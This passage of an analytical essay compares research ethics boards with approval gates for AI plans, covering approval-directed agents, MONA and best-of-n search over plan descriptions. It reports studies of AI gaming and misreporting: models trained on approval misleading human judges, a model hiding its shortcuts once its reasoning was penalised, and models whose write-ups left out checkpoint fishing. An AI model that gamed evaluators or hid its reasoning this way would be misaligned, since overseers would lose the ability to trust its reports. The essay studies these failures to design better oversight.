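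### Why protection is hard to measure

Counting a board's mistakes requires knowing the right answers. Hunter gives the example of researchers who complained that an overzealous committee had hampered the New Zealand arm of their international study. It could equally be that only the New Zealand committee had noticed the risks, and the available facts do not show which description is correct. SACHRP accepts that reasonable boards may reach different verdicts on the same protocol. Drawing on work by Holly Fernandez Lynch of AEREO and colleagues, it suggests asking instead whether a board gives reasons, consults people with the relevant knowledge, explains departures from its own earlier decisions and avoids clear errors. A board could do well on all of these and still overlook the same problems as everyone it consults.

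Serious harm is also too rare to show how well a board is judging research. In Pfizer's phase I trials, research caused about one serious medical problem for every 600 volunteers. At that rate, an average board overseeing 600 such volunteers a year would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no serious problem in any given year, and a board that halved the risk would have a 61 percent chance. Over ten years, the average board would expect ten problems and the better board five, but the average board would still have about a 7 percent chance of five or fewer. By then, most of the members would have changed. A board that reviews more dangerous research would also look worse, however good its judgement.

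A board's effect is also difficult to separate from everyone else's. A careful researcher, a drug regulator or an alert nurse may prevent the same injury. SACHRP thinks the abuses that led to boards being created have probably become less common, but that better training and greater openness may explain some of the improvement. It doubts that anyone could isolate the boards' share without a randomised trial or something similar. An agency could randomly assign minimal-risk studies to quick or full review and compare what happened to the subjects, though no agency would let a random half of refused studies go ahead.

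GAO lists some substitutes, such as surveying research participants, having outsiders audit board meetings, and sending boards mock protocols. Mock protocols look the most useful, because whoever plants a fault in one, as Goldman and Katz did in 1982, knows what the board should find. They test whether members notice known kinds of danger, but not whether members would recognise a new kind. SACHRP warns that boards might focus on whatever is measured, as teachers do when they teach to the test. That risk would be smaller if boards could not tell mock protocols from real ones.

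### How little a board learns from its decisions

These difficulties affect the boards as well as the people who study them. A board usually hears the following after each kind of decision.

| Decision | What the board learns later |
|---|---|
| Rightly approves a study | Usually an uneventful progress report |
| Wrongly approves a study | Often the same uneventful report, and occasionally news of an injury |
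| Rightly refuses a study | Usually nothing |
| Wrongly refuses a study | Usually nothing, apart from the applicant's complaints |

A board member may judge hundreds of protocols without finding out which judgements were wrong, whereas a weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained and can improve with practice. Experience will make the member faster, more confident and better at predicting what colleagues will say, but not necessarily more accurate. Boards are also more likely to learn of wrongful approvals than of wrongful refusals. One death after an approval can change a board's habits for years, while a refusal that leads to many more deaths changes nothing, because nobody connects the deaths with the decision.

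Boards could get somewhat better feedback with little extra work. Before a vote, each member could write down how many subjects they expect to drop out or suffer a serious side effect, and staff could compare these forecasts with the researchers' later reports. Members who consistently overestimated or underestimated risks would find out. But they would still learn nothing about the studies they had refused, or about whether the risks they accepted were worth taking.

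## What carries over to approving the plans of AI systems

Ethics boards seldom hear how their decisions turned out, so they have little chance to improve. One proposal for supervising AI deliberately withholds results from the evaluator, because a system that benefits from good-looking results may learn to stage them. The proposal belongs to a line of work that began in 2014, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described "approval-directed agents".

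### Agents that aim at approval

Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to AI systems that pursue goals. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal might resist correction, since correction would interfere with that goal. An approval-directed agent instead estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up to the original proposal, the agent picks the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), which measures how good the operator would consider the action "upon reflection".

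Approval matters more for an approval-directed agent than for a drug company whose plans go before an ethics board. The company wants to sell a drug and needs the board's approval to do so, and the board only has to separate acceptable plans from unacceptable ones. The agent has no aim apart from taking actions the overseer would rate highly, so the overseer's ratings decide everything it does. If the overseer overrates a bad action, the agent will tend to choose it.

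Christiano argued that such an agent would still be safer, because its failures would tend to be mild. An overseer who rates actions carelessly would get a careless agent, but could notice the problem and fix it. The agent would have no reason to hide the mistake unless the overseer approved of hiding it. People could also start with simple agents and simple overseers and improve both together.

The drawback is that every action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the less able of the two limits the quality of the decisions. In chess, the agent would play the moves that its overseer thinks are good. Christiano later gave the example of an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design without understanding it, or reject it and give up on everything useful that people cannot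 understand.

The rating scale matters too. In another of Christiano's examples, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so the agent drives across. The overseer can prevent this by making the ratings reflect the stakes. If turning back gets 0.999 when the bridge is sound and 1 when it is not, its expected rating is about 0.999, which is higher than the 0.99 for driving across, so the agent turns back.

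A board's verdict has the same fault as the cruder scale. If two plans are equally likely to pass, an applicant who cares only about approval has no reason to prefer the one with the milder worst outcome.

### Rewarding each step by a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a related idea into a training method. Its full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It modifies reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding what it does. For each action, the two methods maximise different totals:

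- ordinary reinforcement learning: the reward now + the expected sum of later rewards, usually with distant ones counting for less
- MONA: the reward now + the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote much better code.

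Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes tests and then code, and that any set of correct tests earns 1 point. The code passes thorough tests half the time, which adds 0.5 points on average, and always passes easy ones, which adds 1. Ordinary training compares totals of 1.5 and 2, so it favours easy tests. Under MONA, the model gets no credit at the first step for passing its own tests later. If the overseer forecasts that thorough tests are worth 0.8 and easy ones 0.2, the totals are 1.8 and 1.2, so MONA favours thorough tests. The overseer only has to prefer thorough tests, even if it does not recognise that writing easy ones is a trick.

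The forecast can come from a person, another model, a prediction market or even a research project. But it must not depend on what happened after the action. Farquhar and colleagues showed that if it does, the model can again be rewarded for arranging results that look good, even when training considers only one step at a time. They also found that fairly noisy forecasts could work well.

This rule makes it harder for evaluators to learn from experience. A developer can use results to measure how accurate the overseer's forecasts are. But if the developer then corrects the overseer and trains the system on the corrected forecasts, outcomes again have some influence on the system's training. The developer would have to decide how much of that risk to accept in return for a better-informed overseer.

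MONA also gives up strategies that people cannot understand in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have rated it poorly at the time. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that AI systems were not yet dangerous enough to justify this loss, and recommended studying MONA for much more capable ones.

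Farquhar and colleagues proved that, at each step, a system trained this way has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, but none to influence later ones. It can therefore still gain by making its present action look better to the overseer than it is. They add that letting the system explain why an action is a good idea can make this more likely. Ethics boards know this problem well, because most of what they review is the applicant's own explanation.

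### Whether judging a plan is easier than making one

Both proposals rely on overseers who can recognise a good plan. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people are too confident that overseers can do this because they generalise from the wrong problems. The class of problems called NP includes only those whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that many of these solutions are hard to find. Since problems with hard-to-check solutions are excluded from NP, the class is not evidence that solutions in general are easy to check.

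Wentworth gave an example where checking something is harder than producing it. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

One reply is that an evaluator does not need to judge every possible plan. If it is unclear whether a submitted program will ever stop, the evaluator can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. Similarly, someone who needs a pile of sand more than six inches tall can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring a borderline one to a millionth of an inch. Ethics boards do much the same when they ask for changes to a study instead of refusing it.

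This is a good answer to the example, but it works only when the evaluator can tell that something is unclear. The file Coast received seemed clear but contained one false statement about FDA clearance. A dishonest applicant has an incentive to write clearly about everything except the flaw.

People who agree with Wentworth also point out that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to find every error. If reviewers faced execution for missing one, few would consider themselves competent. An evaluator has to check everything because an adversary can put a flaw anywhere.

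The strongest response to this is to have a second AI look for flaws. The evaluator then only has to check a specific objection, which is much easier than finding one. In software, a critic can prove that a security flaw exists by demonstrating an attack. Moral objections are harder to settle this way. A critic can make up for an evaluator's lack of attention or knowledge, but not easily for bad values. The 1969 Tuskegee panel, for example, understood its dissenting member's objection but did not act on it.

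### Applicants without careers or consciences

Most researchers would not knowingly injure a subject, even if a board approved it. They also want to keep their jobs and licences, and they can go to prison for fraud. Conscience, reputation and law have therefore already filtered the plans that a board sees. An AI has no career or liberty to lose, although someone can sue the company that runs it. Training may give it something that works like a conscience, but an evaluator would want to find out whether it has.

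This filtering limits what we can infer from the safety record of ethics review. Suppose a board approves every good plan and stops half the bad ones. If 20 of 1,000 plans are bad, it approves 990 plans, 10 of them bad, or 1 percent. If 200 are bad, the same board approves 900 plans, 100 of them bad, or 11 percent. An AI evaluator could match the best ethics committee at catching bad plans and still have a much worse record if the systems it judged proposed bad plans more often than researchers do.

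Applicants and board members also have broadly similar abilities. A surgeon on a board can usually follow what another surgeon is planning. GAO's investigators gave up when two boards asked them for details they could not invent, but a more capable applicant might have fabricated convincing animal results within minutes.

The value of such a question depends on how differently honest and dishonest applicants answer it. Suppose an evaluator thinks an applicant is as likely to be honest as dishonest, and 95 percent of honest applicants can answer well. If only 5 percent of dishonest applicants can, a good answer raises the chance that the applicant is honest to 95 percent. If 90 percent of them can, the chance rises to 51 percent. Harder questions will not help if dishonest applicants can answer those too. The evaluator would need evidence that even a very clever applicant could not produce,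 such as an entry in a database it has no access to, or an experiment that someone else carries out.

### What an evaluator can do to an AI but not to a researcher

In other ways AI systems are much easier to examine than people. A developer can give the same task to hundreds of identical copies of a system and vary one detail at a time. It could ask some copies to describe a plan to a colleague who will carry it out, and others to describe it to an evaluator who may refuse it. If the first group regularly mentions a risk that the second leaves out, the developer has found strategic framing and doesn't need to prove that the system intended it. No board could have compared Parke-Davis's consent forms with the company's internal briefings in this way. A capable system might recognise the test, just as committee members in England knew they were in an exercise, so the result is more reassuring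 when the test resembles ordinary work.

An evaluator can also read the reasoning that many AI systems write before they answer. Before the vote, this reasoning may provide something comparable to the internal Merck documents that outsiders saw only after a lawsuit.

Finally, the developer can choose the evaluator and record every refusal, so the system cannot shop for a lenient evaluator. The developer can also usually stop a system that departs from its plan, which the Zurich commission could not do to the Reddit researchers. But the developer has commercial interests and could shop for a lenient evaluator itself. If it replaces an evaluator that refuses too many plans, outsiders may struggle to tell whether the evaluator was petty or careful, just as they do when a sponsor leaves a board.

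### Searching over descriptions

Even with only one evaluator, an applicant with a bad plan can try many descriptions of it. Suppose the evaluator scores each description, and the scores for this plan follow a bell curve whose average is two standard deviations below the bar for approval. A description chosen at random then has a 2.3 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one of 100 independent descriptions passes is 1 − 0.977^100, or about 90 percent.

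| Descriptions tried | Chance that the best one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 300 | 99.9% |

A researcher could also write 100 versions of a protocol and submit only the one most likely to be approved, but writing them would take months. An AI can write them quickly, and if it can predict the evaluator's scores, it needs to submit only the version with the highest predicted score. A duty to disclose earlier refusals would not help, because the other 99 versions were never submitted and so never refused.

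The 90 percent figure is a worst case, since it assumes that the descriptions are independent and that the AI predicts the scores perfectly. Descriptions of the same plan have a lot in common. If half the variance in scores comes from features that all the descriptions share, the best of 100 passes about 38 percent of the time. If the descriptions are independent but the AI's predictions correlate at only 0.5 with the real scores, the one it picks passes about 20 percent of the time. These chances are still roughly nine to 17 times the chance for a single description.

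The evaluator could raise the bar, but it would have to do so by about 1.5 standard deviations to bring the chance that the best of 100 independent descriptions passes back down to 2.3 percent. This would mostly hurt applicants who do not search. Suppose a plain description of a good plan scores, on average, one standard deviation above the original bar, with the same spread. Its chance of passing would fall from 84 percent to 31 percent. Sponsors that report all their failed animal studies may already face a mild form of this problem.

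It would be better not to let the applicant choose how its plan is described. The evaluator could ask fixed questions about what the plan will do and to whom, or have a separate system summarise the full plan. An applicant could still leave something out of the plan itself, but it would gain much less from clever wording.

Generating many answers and keeping the one that a checker rates highest is already a common technique, known as best-of-n. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* shows that access to a checker can make some otherwise intractable writing tasks tractable. This is useful when the checker is reliable, but if it has blind spots, the same procedure will select answers whose flaws the checker misses, even if nobody intended that.

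### What happens when approval is the reward

Training can have a similar effect over many rounds, since it strengthens whatever earned approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval, without telling them to mislead anyone. They then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers to programming problems and questions about long texts. People approved of the answers more often after the training, but the answers were no more correct. Approvals of wrong answers rose by about 24 percent for the questions and 18 percent for the programs.

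The models were small and are now well out of date, and the judges were in a hurry, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. The mechanism is still relevant because some boards once spent only a minute or two on each review, and an evaluator that must approve thousands of AI actions a day may not have much longer.

More recent evidence concerns the written reasoning that makes AI systems easier to examine. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

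Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, the model came to use 61 percent fewer words associated with shortcuts, but features of its solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably made the model mention its shortcuts less often in the first run.

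One small run cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but people behave similarly. The Merck employee who wrote "let's not call it that in our internal documents" was also removing a word without changing the conduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

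An evaluator at an approval gate can safely refuse a plan because of a worrying sentence in its reasoning. But if the developer then trains on the refusal, the next model may learn to leave such sentences out. The developer would do better to use the sentence to find and correct the underlying problem.

A model's reasoning is also less informative if the model can easily control what it writes there. Cheng points out that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist.

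### Research reports that left things out

The research group Epoch AI found omissions of a kind that review boards would recognise. It asked two models to invent a better way of training AI, giving each up to 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It measured their results against a recent method devised by human researchers, which the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of that method's improvement after an adjustment for speed, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

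The models' write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to score well by chance. Their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also described their methods in great detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

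Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. The same is true of the sponsors' brochures and of protocols padded with dull detail. The repeated runs also resemble the practice of some researchers in the Danish trials, who measured several outcomes and reported the best. Owen and Bye are unsure how much the models were deliberately cheating and how much they were confused, but an evaluator who sees only the write-up would be misled either way.

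These were reports on finished work, and a model might describe a plan differently. The people at Epoch also had great advantages over a board. They had the code, the results of every run and the models' reasoning, and they knew what a good answer looked like, but they still had to check every result by hand. From the two write-ups alone, they could have noticed that Fable 5 had repeated some runs, but probably not that Sol had done the same.

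### AI models as judges of plans

If people are too slow to judge every plan, developers will want AI models to do it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by an AI, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The models then had to predict which of two proposals the researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the 92 pairs of proposals. Guessing would give 50 percent, and another human researcher would agree an estimated 77 percent of the time.

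These results correspond to kappas of 0.20 for the model and 0.54 for the human. With so few pairs, each model's margin of error was about 10 percentage points, and almost all the models were statistically hard to tell from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests does not seem to guarantee this kind of judgement.

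The human figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before discussion. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent for preferences they felt strongly about. It reached 77 percent only when Baig and colleagues kept just the pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. That filtering is sensible for a test, which needs clear answers to mark a model against. But an evaluator approving plans cannot discard the ones experts disagree on, and those may matter most.

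The gain from discussion supports the boards' existing practice of discussing proposals in meetings. Some of the researchers' disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread a proposal. A meeting can correct a misreading with little effort. Several AI evaluators could discuss a plan in the same way, but if they are copies of one model, they may all have misread the same sentence, and discussion might not reveal the error.

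TASTE tests whether models can identify the better research proposal, using experts' opinions as the right answers. It doesn't test whether they can judge which proposal is morally acceptable. A model could be poor at ranking research ideas but good at noticing that a plan would hurt someone. TASTE's results are most relevant to the part of a verdict that depends on forecasting, such as whether a study is likely to produce knowledge worth the risk.

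AI judges can also react to features that should not matter. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tested 14 models on 502 choices from research and engineering, notes that many models change their answer when the two options swap places. It therefore asks every question in both orders and counts a model as correct only if it chooses correctly both times.

A developer can easily extend this precaution to wording. Ceci, Peters and Plotkin needed 157 university boards to learn how a study's stated aim affected its chances of approval. With an AI evaluator, a developer could describe one plan in 100 ways that leave the facts unchanged and see how often the verdict changes. This would directly estimate how much an applicant could gain by searching for a favorable description. The developer could then refuse to rely on any approval that depended on the wording.

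Another worry is that the applicant may be good at predicting AI evaluators. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what its user wants. This is one observer's impression, and a model that is good at pleasing graders in general may not be able to predict a particular one. But an applicant has a better chance of guessing what will pass if it and its evaluator come from the same company and learned from similar data.

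### Language models in ethics applications

Researchers can now use language models to write their ethics applications, so a well-written leaflet is weaker evidence of a careful researcher than it used to be. *IdeaTaste* (2026) shows how much a proposal's writing and its plan can differ in quality. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six models with the papers that scientists later published in the same fields. When experts reviewed a selection without knowing who wrote them, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

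This helps honest researchers with poor English and the people who have to read the consent form. The board loses some information about the applicant, but members can still ask questions in person to find out whether the researcher understands the study.

Language models could also help boards read applications. In *Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review* (2025), Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose models adapted to the literature on research ethics and to an institution's own records. The models would screen applications before review, check decisions for consistency and support members' judgements, while people stayed in charge. Showing that such a system protects subjects would require trials.

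The most promising use of a model is to check plain facts. Boards in Goldman and Katz's experiment missed different gaps in the same consent forms, and a model could check every form against the full list of required items. It could also compare two versions of a protocol and point out changes the applicant had not listed, such as the raised ammonia limit in the trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger. A board member can confirm either kind of finding by checking the documents.

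Using a model to predict the verdict is riskier. A model trained on a board's past decisions will also learn its habits, including any tendency to quibble over leaflets while approving starting doses with little scrutiny. If many boards use the same model, they will disagree less, but a description that misleads one may then mislead them all. Applicants could also run the model on their own drafts and revise them until it predicted approval. Some revisions would fix real faults, but others would only remove the wording that revealed them. To check for this, a board could have its members review a random sample of the applications the model had passed, without telling them the model's prediction.
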